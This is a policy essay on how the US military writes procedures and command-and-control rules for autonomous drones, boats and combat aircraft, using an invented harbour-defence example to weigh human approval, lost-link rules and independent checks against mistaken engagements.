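In 2025, Hegseth's Pentagon decided to abolish the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The reform lets the services approve most of their own requirements, while the Joint Requirements Oversight Council focuses on ranking the operational problems they share. Mondaq's *Highlighting Key Takeaways From The Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lists the memorandum on this reform as one of three that the Pentagon released with its new purchasing strategy on 7 November 2025.

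The change should save time, but it removes a chance for officers from other services to ask how a new weapon would affect them. Directive 3000.09 still requires joint procedures, so their questions should come up eventually, though perhaps after the company has finalized the design of the gun's radio link.

Hegseth has also told the Pentagon to reinvent its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) and operational concepts as if today's AI had existed when people first wrote them, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. This makes procedures a larger part of adopting AI, but the stated aim is military dominance rather than fewer mistakes. An old step that looks redundant may have been added after an accident, so whoever rewrites a procedure from scratch needs to know why each step exists.

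### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. A central purpose was to defend Taiwan. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that a war over Taiwan would require weapons that can finish a mission when jamming cuts off communication.

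The Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, welcomed Replicator but warned the Pentagon against building new drones to suit its existing tactics. It recommended adapting working methods to the drones already available and assuming from the start that operators would make up for the limits of autonomy. The Navy had learned this with the Orca, a very large uncrewed submarine. The Orca could not carry out patrols of several months without extensive human support, so the Navy changed its concept of operations and gave it shorter trips to lay mines.

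Replicator fell well short of its target. Petraeus and Flanagan write that it delivered only hundreds of systems, but they give no source or breakdown by type.

The work on doctrine and training also lagged. Campbell and McCubrey, writing before the deadline, found that efforts to equip units had overshadowed efforts to staff and train them. Congress had stressed the need to address all the DOTMLPF-P categories, but Campbell and McCubrey judged that nobody had yet fully considered them. They cite a squadron that the Navy established in early 2024 to field hundreds of small drone boats. The squadron admitted that it had "no guidance or reference we can turn to", and its members were writing the instruction manuals, qualification standards, concepts of operations and TTPs themselves.

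Sailors had to draft procedures for the Navy's drone boats while the boats were still being developed. Because they used the boats, they were well placed to notice impractical steps, but they had no older manual to compare their drafts with. Navy drone boats have since had accidents in tests, though poor procedures were not necessarily to blame.

In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, Petraeus and Flanagan argue that Replicator concentrated on buying hardware and neglected how autonomous formations would fight. They use "formation" to mean a group of drones, vehicles and sensors that coordinate with each other and carry out a commander's plan even when out of contact. In March 2026 they wrote that the United States had no joint doctrine for such formations and had not told any major command to write it. The introduction to Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (2026),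 a West Point publication, says more generally that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability."

The squadron's account supports part of this charge, since it shows users starting without any guidance. But the Pentagon may have classified plans for using Replicator's drones, so the lack of a public doctrine does not prove that planners had no concept. Petraeus and Flanagan want sound concepts, and doctrine based on them, before the military fields autonomous systems on a large scale. Yet nobody can learn how a formation behaves without enough machines to form one. Their call for experiments that feed lessons back into the concepts suggests a compromise, in which the Pentagon buys enough drones to learn from and waits for tested procedures before buying thousands.

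They returned to the subject in The Hill in April 2026, after the Pentagon requested about $55 billion for autonomous warfare. In *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake*, they recall how the military bought large numbers of Predator drones during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Keeping one continuous patrol in the air took nearly 150 people, including pilots, mechanics and image analysts, so trained staff ran short before aircraft did. This is good evidence that having drones does not by itself make a force able to use them. It is weaker evidence about mistakes, because a shortage of crews may just mean fewer flights. The shortage becomes a safety problem if commanders respond by shortening the training or giving each crew more drones.

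### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force started earlier on the procedures for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed jets designed to fly with fighters. It created an Experimental Operations Unit so that operators could use the aircraft before general fielding. Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units, drafted three volumes of flying manuals. These probably cover training, crew evaluation and operating procedures respectively, which is how the Air Force usually divides the manuals for its other aircraft.

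Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A. He read the drafts and describes their weakness in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026). Outsiders have to rely largely on his account. He works at the headquarters of the command that wrote the manuals, but the views are his own.

Search objects that no existing guidance teaches operators to tell whether unexpected behaviour by the new aircraft is a malfunction or a better solution than the one they had in mind. On older aircraft, crews treat unexpected behaviour as a fault. If a remotely piloted drone loses its link, for instance, it follows a fixed set of actions that the crew knows in advance. The new aircraft carry what Search calls an agent, software that finds its own way of carrying out a command, so an unexpected turn may not be a fault.

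His example is a routine patrol in which one corner of the patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but the agent might stop following the boundary and cut across the area to cover more ground. An operator who assumes a fault would override a sensible decision, while one who assumes the agent has found a better route might ignore a real navigation error and let it hit another aircraft.

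Search faced a simple version of this problem in flight tests. When the autonomy software first flew one of the aircraft, it had to hold a set altitude and speed inside a marked area and decide which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance, which reduced the risk of a collision. An expert on the software was always on call, but crews in combat will not usually have such an expert or so much empty airspace.

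#### The proposed "agent manual"

Search proposes one manual for supervising agents, whichever aircraft they fly. The types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft share an autonomy core that is separate from the airframe, so a lesson about the software on one type may apply to another. With a shared manual, the Air Force could pass on such a lesson once instead of amending every aircraft's manual. It already has manuals that cover a mission across many aircraft, such as those for flight testing and evacuating patients.

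The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. Close air support (attacks near friendly troops) and a strike deep in enemy territory are very different jobs for a human pilot. Search suggests that an agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to the strike mission than to close air support in an area with a different shape.

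The rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare. A fighter pilot intercepting an enemy may be able to send the agent only one command every five minutes. A task that needs frequent correction is then riskier than it would be with an operator at a desk using the same software.

Finally, Search wants probabilities in place of instinct. Simulators could give operators a map of how reliably the agent performs each task under given conditions. A made-up case illustrates how this might work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 unexpected turns in simulated patrols and 50 of them, or 5 percent, come from faults. Overriding a good turn costs one unit of lost patrol coverage, while leaving a faulty turn alone costs ten units on average. The expected costs per turn are:

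- with good sensor data, 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for leaving the agent alone and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for overriding it, so the operator should leave it alone;
- with poor sensor data, if 40 percent of unexpected turns are faults, 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it alone and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for overriding it, so the operator should override.

The choice changes when the chance of a fault exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. An operator could not calculate this in flight, but the manual's writers could do so beforehand and provide a simple rule: "override unexpected turns when the sensor warning is on."

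Search rejects some easier remedies. He thinks a manual that told crews only to expect the unexpected would be too vague to use, and that amending Directive 3000.09 would put fine technical detail into a document meant for broad policy. He also opposes having senior leaders tell units how to use the aircraft, because he thinks the people who use them in combat should decide what is useful.

#### Can the Air Force measure surprise?

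The proposal depends on good probabilities, which would be hard to get. Even 300 trials without a fault cannot fully rule out a fault rate of 1 percent. A manual that covered ten tasks, three levels of sensor quality and three levels of operator workload would have 90 combinations, so running 300 trials of each would take 27,000 trials. The Air Force might have to repeat many of them after each software update. Only a simulator could run so many, and Search warns that sensor data in real missions may be worse than in training. He also notes that a bug in the latest update can make an agent fail, however much training it has had.

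Operators who learn that surprises are often good may also be slower to stop a real malfunction. The manual could limit this risk by listing behaviour that the operator must always correct, such as leaving the permitted area or closing on a friendly aircraft. Search's planned heading in the flight test worked in much this way, since he could act without first working out why the agent had turned.

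He argues from flight experience, and nobody has yet published a comparison of crews with and without an agent manual. But he identifies a real gap in the early drafts. Unlike the drone-boat squadron, the Air Force had something to start from, but it carried over an assumption from older aircraft that may not suit the new ones. Because the manuals are still drafts, it can correct this before most operators have learned the old habit.

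### Ukraine's faster exchange

In Ukraine, engineers work alongside combat units, and supply chains are short. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks and its hardware every few weeks. If a new Russian jammer cuts a crew's links to its drones, the crew can tell the engineers at once and change its tactics when the next version arrives. In the United States, the same report might pass through several headquarters and take months.

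The two writers contrast this pace with the 15 to 20 months NATO takes to revise its doctrine. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a software update and a doctrine are different things. American units can also change a local procedure in days, and a principle such as "identify before firing" should not change every two weeks. The useful comparison is between how long it takes to change the machine and how long it takes to change the instructions that depend on it.

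Planning still matters in this faster system. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive carried out entirely with uncrewed systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders while drones provided surveillance and dropped bombs. Pilots in separate places coordinated the machines by watching shared video and timing their actions by hand. The brigade lost no machines to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan credit to careful planning and disciplined communications.

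That is one successful attack, and it provides little evidence about mistakes. Fast updates show that Ukraine can adapt, but the number of updates does not measure how often a new version led a crew to hit the wrong target. An army fighting for national survival may also accept risks that a peacetime force would not. The American base can adopt the direct contact between crews and engineers without adopting the willingness to field a version after a few days of trials.

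To speed up American doctrine, Petraeus and Flanagan suggest letting regional commanders publish interim guidance that units can test and refine before the full joint process ends. They also want to station the people who develop concepts with operational units. The Army and Marine Corps have moved faster before, publishing their 2006 counterinsurgency manual ten months after drafting began. Interim guidance would reduce the time crews spend with an outdated manual. But if commanders in Europe and the Pacific wrote different rules for the same drone, a unit that moved between them would have to unlearn one set. Such a move would be less likely to cause an accident if the interim guidance had an expiry date and all commands shared a list of fixed safety rules.

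### Who would write the procedures now?

In June 2026, after Petraeus and Flanagan wrote their essay, Hegseth put a single manager in charge of most small and medium-sized drones, drone boats, ground robots, autonomy software and counter-drone systems. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager refines requirements, decides when a system is ready for mass production, and oversees operational tests, tactics development and DOTMLPF-P analysis. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

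This puts a drone and its tactics, techniques and procedures under one official, who can hold the drone back until they are ready. But the same official has to deliver drones quickly, under a memorandum that calls speed of execution "paramount". The power to hold back a drone is useful only if the official is willing to report a delay. The official also has no authority over the operational use of forces, so commanders still decide how to fight with the drones.

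On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. He set up Project Agincourt to prepare for it. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that a force needs a system built to adapt more than it needs any one type of drone. Project Agincourt will try out what he calls "warfighting acquisition", which connects operators with companies and moves decisions and money closer to frontline units. He also announced new career fields, which could keep experienced operators in the job long enough to improve the procedures they use.

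In a letter of 19 October, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also promised to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand. These trials are a better test than paperwork, provided the judges count friendly aircraft hit by mistake as well as enemy drones destroyed. The letter did not give a date for the start of operational testing.

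A joint task force for autonomous warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review. It has absorbed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which grew out of Replicator. Accounts differ on where the task force sits in the Pentagon. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* puts it inside Special Operations Command, while Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech*, reported that it answers to the new portfolio manager. Both may be right, because Hegseth's June memorandum gave the manager oversight of the old group without moving its staff.

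Smaller organisations will do much of the writing. Task Force Easy, which works on small attack drones and ground robots, has orders to form a team that defines tactics, training and standards and helps the Army's combat training centres evaluate new equipment. The Navy opened a centre in Virginia on 24 September with a similar job for its own drones. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, said it will turn operational experience into training, TTPs and standards for the whole fleet (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). It will also test drones when communications are poor or absent. Caudle acknowledged that much of the Navy's earlier work had advanced separately in the air, on the surface and underwater.

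The Department of Defense (2025) ordered the Army to merge the command that wrote its doctrine with the one that developed its future equipment, which should make it easier to work on both together. In October 2026 the Army's acting secretary also ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

| Organisation | Work on procedures | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Command | Flying manuals for Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Three volumes in draft |
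| Task Force Easy | Tactics, training and standards for small attack drones and ground robots | Has orders to form a team |
| Navy centre in Virginia | Training, TTPs and standards for naval drones | Opened in September |
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Oversees tactics development and DOTMLPF-P analysis | In place since June |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Joint doctrine and TTPs under Directive 3000.09 | Had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations in March, according to Petraeus and Flanagan |
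| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not yet clear | Initial capability due by 1 October 2027 |

The new command's role in writing procedures is uncertain. In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser described its approved mission as joining the armed forces with industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems and help forces adapt. The mission, as quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, does not mention doctrine or training. The memo set deadlines of 4 December for instructions to the services on robotics careers and 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also create its own component of the command. These components could share procedures between services,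 or they could increase the number of groups writing them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a rival to Hegseth's plan, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in section 917 of its draft defence act. The National Law Review describes it as similar but with less authority over purchasing. It would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The testing authority matters for procedures because the command could test a drone together with the crew and manual it would have in war. In October the proposal appeared only in the Senate's version of the act. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

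The services and their task forces will write most of the procedures for at least the next year. Until the Chairman issues joint procedures, a base's gun crew, helicopter pilots and visiting drone unit may follow different rules, and the base commander has to reconcile them in the local concept of operations.

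## How a concept of operations assigns command and control

The command and control entries in a concept of operations (CONOPS) state who may give which order, how the order reaches the machines, and what the machines do if it never arrives. A playbook integrates command and control if every page includes these entries with the tactics. Without them, a page on intercepting a fast boat might give the approach angle and the firing range, but the crew would have to work out during the attack who may approve the shot.

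The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran field exercises in which people commanded swarms of robots in mock towns. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play" and made small adjustments to it, much as a quarterback does in American football.

Navies need such plays for their drones soon. The US Navy's stock of small drone boats grew from four to hundreds during 2025, according to a Navy captain cited in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026). *Unmanned Vessels Proliferate in today's "Hybrid Navy Extravaganza"* (Marine Technology News, 2026) shows that many companies build these boats, some with their own autonomy software, so a commander may receive boats from more than one maker.

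### Twelve boats at a harbour mouth

This example and its numbers are invented. Twelve armed drone boats, six from maker A and six from maker B, guard the approach to a naval base. The enemy attacks with uncrewed boats full of explosives, which travel at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. The defenders detect them 6 nautical miles from the harbour mouth and want to stop them before they come within 1 nautical mile, which leaves ten minutes. A watch officer and three operators control the drone boats from a room on shore.

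| Entry | Rule | Mistake it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire only inside a box 6 miles long and 4 wide, and never towards the shore or the shipping channel | A strike in the wrong place | A boat must break off a chase at the edge, and permission to continue takes 5 minutes |
| Time | Permission to fire lapses after each four-hour watch | Firing after the alert has ended | 1 minute to renew |
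| Target types | Uncrewed attack boats only | An attack on people, or on vessels absent from the tests | A crewed attacker is left to a patrol ship, which needs 5 minutes longer |
| Activation | Only the harbour commander arms the boats, after checking that the waves are within tested limits | Use beyond tested conditions | 3 minutes if an attack comes without warning |
| Approval to fire | The watch officer approves each target, once it has ignored a radio call and one boat from each maker has filmed it | Wrong identification | 2 minutes of the officer's time per target |
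| Supervision | One operator for every four boats | Failure to intervene | Four boats stop patrolling if an operator is missing |
| Lost link | After 15 seconds of silence, a boat ceases fire and goes to a holding point | Shots that nobody can correct | The boat stops defending the harbour |
| Change of watch | Operators hand over two boats at a time, and each boat takes orders from one station only | Two people in control, or nobody | Slower responses for 10 minutes |
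| Stop | Any operator can stop all firing, but only the watch officer can restart it | Failure to intervene | 1 minute to lift a mistaken stop |
| Notice to friendly forces | Patrol ships, aircraft and the port's traffic office receive the box, the hours and the boats' positions | Friendly systems harming one another | Friendly vessels wait up to 5 minutes to enter the box |

The boats count as semi-autonomous under US policy because the watch officer selects each target. The policy would also let the commander omit the approval entry, and the boats would then choose their own targets under supervision. In that case, the Department of Defense's exemption for base defence could excuse them from senior review. Since the policy allows either arrangement, the CONOPS has to specify how much a person must approve.

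The last entry depends on equipment as well as paperwork. Federal Times' *Autonomous surface vessels to join Pentagon’s global C2 network* (2025) describes a plan by the boat maker HavocAI and the contractor SAIC to connect drone boats to Link 16, a data network that American and allied forces share. A helicopter crew with Link 16 could then see the boats' positions without calling the harbour. The port's traffic office would still have to warn civilians, such as fishing crews, who don't have access to the network.

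### How many boats can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control. Researchers estimate it by dividing the time a robot can work unattended by the time it needs from its operator. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), prior work found that an operator could command eight to twelve robots.

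If a harbour boat on a quiet patrol can run unattended for 240 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 240/30, or eight boats per operator. If it can run unattended for only 120 seconds while tracking a suspicious vessel, the fan-out falls to four. The playbook uses the lower figure because operators have the most to correct during an attack. Even four may be too many, since the formula is based on evenly spaced demands and every boat can need attention at once during an attack.

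DARPA's exercises produced a much higher number. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one commander completed missions with 100 robots of different kinds, although the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the overload lasted only a few minutes at a time, but at the harbour a few minutes could be a third of the time available. Completing a mission also does not show that an overloaded commander would have noticed a wrong target.

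Sudden changes in the number of machines can also affect an operator's accuracy. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, but when it changed by eight, accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease.

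The viewers were volunteers recruited online, and their task was much simpler than supervising armed boats, so the study can't be used to set the number of boats per operator in the harbour. But it does give a reason to avoid sudden jumps in that number. If two of the three operators had to leave, the third would otherwise go from supervising four boats to twelve. Under the supervision entry, the other eight boats stop patrolling.

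### Passing control from one person to another

A change of watch creates a different risk, because an incoming operator may not know which boats are armed or which targets the officer has approved. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists confusion about a system's mode among the known problems of supervising automated ships. Handing over two boats at a time lets the operators confirm each boat's state aloud before control passes.

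Staff at two stations may also each believe that their station is in charge. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote (2024) imagines a war over Taiwan in which a headquarters loses contact with its subordinates. Two command posts assume the main role, and both order the same unit to fire. The unit's software rejects the conflicting orders, which prompts the posts to return to their assigned roles. The harbour boats could similarly reject orders from any station not currently assigned to them.

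That rule creates a problem if the assigned station is destroyed. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question for uncrewed vessels that depend on a larger ship. The question is practical, since the Navy announced in October 2026 that an aircraft carrier strike group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel. The harbour playbook needs to name a successor, such as the patrol ship, and state how long the control room must be silent before that successor takes over. If the period is too short, a brief radio fault could result in two rival commanders, as in Hinote's example.

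### Breaking the playbook with jamming

Suppose eight explosive boats enter the box at night while the enemy jams the harbour's radio link. The watch officer has already approved two targets, and a drone boat is firing at one of them. After 15 seconds without a message, the drone boat stops firing and moves to its holding point.

The lost-link entry has prevented the drone boat from continuing to shoot when nobody could correct it. The approval and stop entries are useless here because both kinds of order travel over the jammed link. But the attackers can now approach the harbour unopposed, and an enemy who learns the rule can disable the whole defence by jamming the link. The playbook therefore needs another entry assigning someone to cover the box when the boats withdraw. The patrol ship could do it if it is close enough and its crew knows the job has passed to them.

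The commander could also let the boats keep fighting. From 2012 until 2023, Pentagon policy required designers to prevent semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from selecting new targets after losing communications. A boat could still finish an attack on a target an operator had already selected. The 2023 directive has no equivalent clause, although its general rule on time and area limits still applies.

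Machines can do useful work without a link. In DARPA's CODE programme, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation, according to *GURU* (2026). At the harbour, a compromise would let a boat that loses its link continue against an approved target for one more minute. This would stop some attackers, but the watch officer could not cancel a mistaken approval during that minute.

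False navigation signals would expose a weakness in the area entry. If an enemy used them to shift a boat's calculated position by half a mile, the boat could fire into the shipping channel while its software placed it inside the box. The lost-link rule would not apply, because the radio link would still work. An operator with three other boats to watch might not notice that the shore radar showed the boat somewhere else. A better rule would make the boat hold fire whenever its calculated position and the radar position differ by more than 200 metres.

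### Breaking it with a civilian speedboat

On another afternoon, a speedboat heads for the harbour at 30 knots with an injured passenger. Its radio is broken, it is outside the shipping channel, and a closed cabin hides everyone on board. The software on the nearest drone boat classifies it as an uncrewed attacker.

The area and time entries do not protect the speedboat, because it is inside the box during an alert. The target entry should protect it by limiting the boats to attacking uncrewed vessels, but the boats apply that rule through the same software that made the mistake. The radio call makes matters worse, because a boat with a broken radio and a hostile boat would both fail to answer, and a tired officer may take the silence as confirmation that the speedboat is hostile.

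Under the approval entry, the officer can catch the error if the second drone boat films the speedboat from behind and the picture shows people through the cabin door. Any operator who sees them can use the stop entry, even if the officer has already approved the shot. The notice entry may also help, because the passenger's family may have phoned the port's traffic office. But the traffic office would need a direct line to the watch officer, and the table only requires information to go from the watch officer to the traffic office.

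If the officer sees only a label reading "hostile" and approves it, the approval adds delay but no protection. With a single contact, the officer can do better by calling the traffic office, since about eight minutes remain after the two for approval. During a mass attack, the officer may have no time for the call.

### Clark's case for fewer human steps

Bryan Clark (2023), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, argued in testimony to Congress about Replicator that, in most missions, greater operator involvement is more likely to reduce performance than improve it. Until this century, he said, American forces worked together mainly by aligning their doctrine and procedures, because people operated nearly all the equipment. Machines can now exchange information directly, so fewer people need to relay it.

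The mass attack on the harbour illustrates his point. At two minutes per target, the watch officer needs 16 minutes to approve eight targets but has only ten. The officer can approve five, and the other three attackers reach the harbour even if every drone boat works perfectly. A human relay would leave time for even fewer approvals, because operators would have to read out positions to one another before the boats could divide up the targets.

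Clark also objects to binding drones to crewed units because those units follow well-defined doctrine, which helps China's military predict them and plan attacks on their weak points. The jamming example supports this objection too, since the enemy gained an advantage by knowing the lost-link rule.

But Clark was writing about performance against an enemy, and he gave no measurements to support his claim about operators. A change that stops more attackers may also cause more speedboats to be hit. In his comparison with a warehouse, simple robots move the goods while humans recognise and pick up objects of different sizes, and recognition is also the task that most needs a person in the harbour.

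Direct links between machines can also fail. *Navy Interoperability*, by CNA, a research organisation that has long tested naval systems, describes weapons systems that misinterpreted or failed to receive one another's messages, even though all the messages were supposed to follow common standards. Clark does not think software can replace doctrine altogether. In a Hudson Institute study, he and Dan Patt conclude that joint operations now need both technical and doctrinal integration.

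### Where a person should approve

Hinote, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, proposes dividing tasks between people and machines. People would decide whether to use lethal force and set its limits, including the area, the period and the kinds of target. Machines would identify individual targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. People and machines would choose tactics together. Only people would decide to stop early or judge that the software was not working properly. Hinote calls these hypotheses and expects some to prove wrong.

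Giving the officer a veto is quicker than the harbour's approval rule because the boats don't have to wait for an answer. It is also riskier if he is busy, because the attack goes ahead unless he stops it. With eight contacts on the screen, he might not get to the speedboat in time to veto an attack on it.

Hinote wants people to have the tools and training to correct the software while it keeps working, because turning it off and reverting to human command in the middle of a battle would slow a force badly. The harbour's stop entry partly allows this, because the boats cease fire but continue to steer, film and track. An operator could then remove the speedboat from the target list without losing sight of the real attackers.

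In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue against relying on a person's final approval of a strike, because the machine's earlier choices about positions and priorities may already have left that person few options. Requiring approval at every intermediate step would be too slow, so they would build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as limits and weights on what it may do. Goals and policy limits would change slowly, while the machine's responses to local conditions could change fast.

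At the harbour, this would keep the box and the target list fixed while the boats chose their own routes. But limits written in advance cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and nobody foresaw a silent speedboat with a closed cabin. Annett and Giordano present a framework but no trial of it, so it is too early to know whether it would reduce mistakes.

In the harbour, it would be better to let the officer approve several targets at once. The drone boats would still count as semi-autonomous if those targets formed a specific group. If the officer can check eight boats approaching in formation and approve them together in three minutes, the drone boats have seven minutes left to stop them. The officer could approve the speedboat by mistake if it is travelling close to the formation, so the playbook could require a picture of every vessel before a group approval and exclude any vessel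 that joined later.

Human approval is worth the delay when a person has information the machines lack and enough time to use it. Unlike the boats, the officer can learn about the injured passenger from the traffic office. The officer has no such advantage in steering the boats or dividing targets between them, so requiring approval for those decisions would take time needed for identification.

### When boats from two makers obey the same rule

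The harbour commander wants to save ammunition and adds a rule that only one boat may engage each target. Both makers comply, but maker A's software assigns each target to the nearest boat, while maker B's assigns it to the boat that detected it first.

If an A-boat detects an attacker first but a B-boat is nearer, each boat leaves the target to the other and neither fires. If a B-boat detects it first but an A-boat is nearer, both fire, and one may be in the other's line of fire. Both boats are working properly and following their makers' versions of the rule. A perfect radio link would not help, because the boats would still apply different versions of the rule to the same positions. Testing either type alone would not reveal the problem.

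Software from different makers can also disagree about what a target is. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical case in 2035 in which two attack drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One identifies it with high confidence as an enemy tank, the other as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents a person from resolving the disagreement, and the drones' batteries are running low. The harbour playbook could state that when the boats' systems disagree about a target, the boats must hold fire until a person has checked it. If the link were down, the boats would cease fire whether or not their systems disagreed.

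Crews solve many such problems through training, common TTPs or talking. In a CNAS report (2025), Josh Wallin points out that autonomous systems cannot rely on informal coordination, so somebody has to program the coordination in advance. Most existing technical standards cover how machines communicate. Wallin proposes behavioural standards that would also cover how machines act around one another, such as how they avoid conflicting movements and fire. One such standard could require every maker's boats to assign a target to the nearest boat and break ties by hull number.

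Wallin also wants developers to share simulation tools, so that maker A can find conflicts between its boats and maker B's before either company delivers its boats. Testers would then certify that the systems are compatible. For the harbour, this would mean testing mixed groups of boats under the playbook's rules before they guard a real port.

### The sea's existing standard

Sailors already have standard rules of behaviour in the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGs. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the main cases. When two vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the vessel with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other normally keeps its course and speed. A captain can therefore predict another vessel's next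 move without contacting it.

Shared rules have worked well in trials with autonomous vessels. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports that two vessels running the same planning software never collided or broke a rule in ten head-on and ten crossing encounters. When they met head-on, each vessel planned half of the avoiding turn and predicted that the other would do the rest.

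*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) tested the idea on 2,000 simulated situations in which the vessels' shortest paths crossed. Vessels that shared one rule-following model never collided, and about 98 percent reached their destination. When the researchers mixed them with other vessels, some collided with vessels that did not react according to the rules. The benefit therefore depends on everyone following the standard, which an enemy boat will not do and the civilian speedboat may not do either.

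Two makers can also read the same rule differently. Many provisions in COLREGs are ambiguous because they were written for people to interpret. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) finds that turning them into code remains difficult, particularly when several vessels interact or the sensors give an incomplete picture. Twelve drone boats around eight attackers would face both problems. A standard for firing would be even harder to turn into code, since it must also deal with disputed identities and an enemy who exploits predictable behaviour.

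The Navy has not clearly assigned anyone to write such a standard. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*, one office sets technical standards for the Navy's autonomous systems, while the new centre in Virginia develops their tactics, techniques and procedures. A rule about which boat fires first falls partly to each, because engineers have to program it and crews have to know it.

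Until the makers share such a rule, the harbour commander can keep the two types apart, with A-boats north of the shipping channel and B-boats south of it. Separating them prevents most conflicts over targets, but when an attacker crosses the channel, a person has to order the handover from one group to the other. It also slows identification, because the second picture has to come from across the channel. The approval entry requires a picture from each maker's boat because two copies of the same software may make the same mistake.

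## Why procedures might prevent accidents, and how they fail in theory

A second check, like the harbour's second picture, is useful only if it can catch errors the first one missed. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much it helps for the two checks to be independent.

Suppose the radar at the air base follows 1,000 tracks (moving objects in the air) in a month, of which 10 are hostile and 990 are friendly. The gun's software correctly flags 90 percent of the hostile tracks, or 9, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the friendly ones, or about 50. So about 85 percent of the flagged tracks are friendly. The software is right about most tracks, but there are so many friendly aircraft that even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The imbalance can be larger in war. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) reports that during the 2003 invasion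 of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while American Patriot missile batteries made only 11 engagements.

The base then requires an officer to compare every flagged track with a separate source, such as the control tower's flight list, before the gun fires. This check clears 90 percent of the friendly tracks and confirms 95 percent of the hostile ones.

| Rule | Friendly tracks engaged | Hostile tracks engaged | Friendly share |
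|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on every flagged track | 49.5 | 9 | 85% |
| Independent check | 49.5 × 0.10 = 4.95 | 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 | 37% |
| Checker accepts the software's label 60% of the time | 49.5 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 31.68 | 9 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 8.82 | 78% |

The value of a procedure depends largely on how independent it is of the machine. The independent check prevents the gun from firing on nine out of ten of the wrongly flagged friendly aircraft, and on average it lets less than half an extra attacker through. In the last row, the officer still signs for every track but often just agrees with the software, and the gun fires on more than six times as many friendly aircraft as with the independent check.

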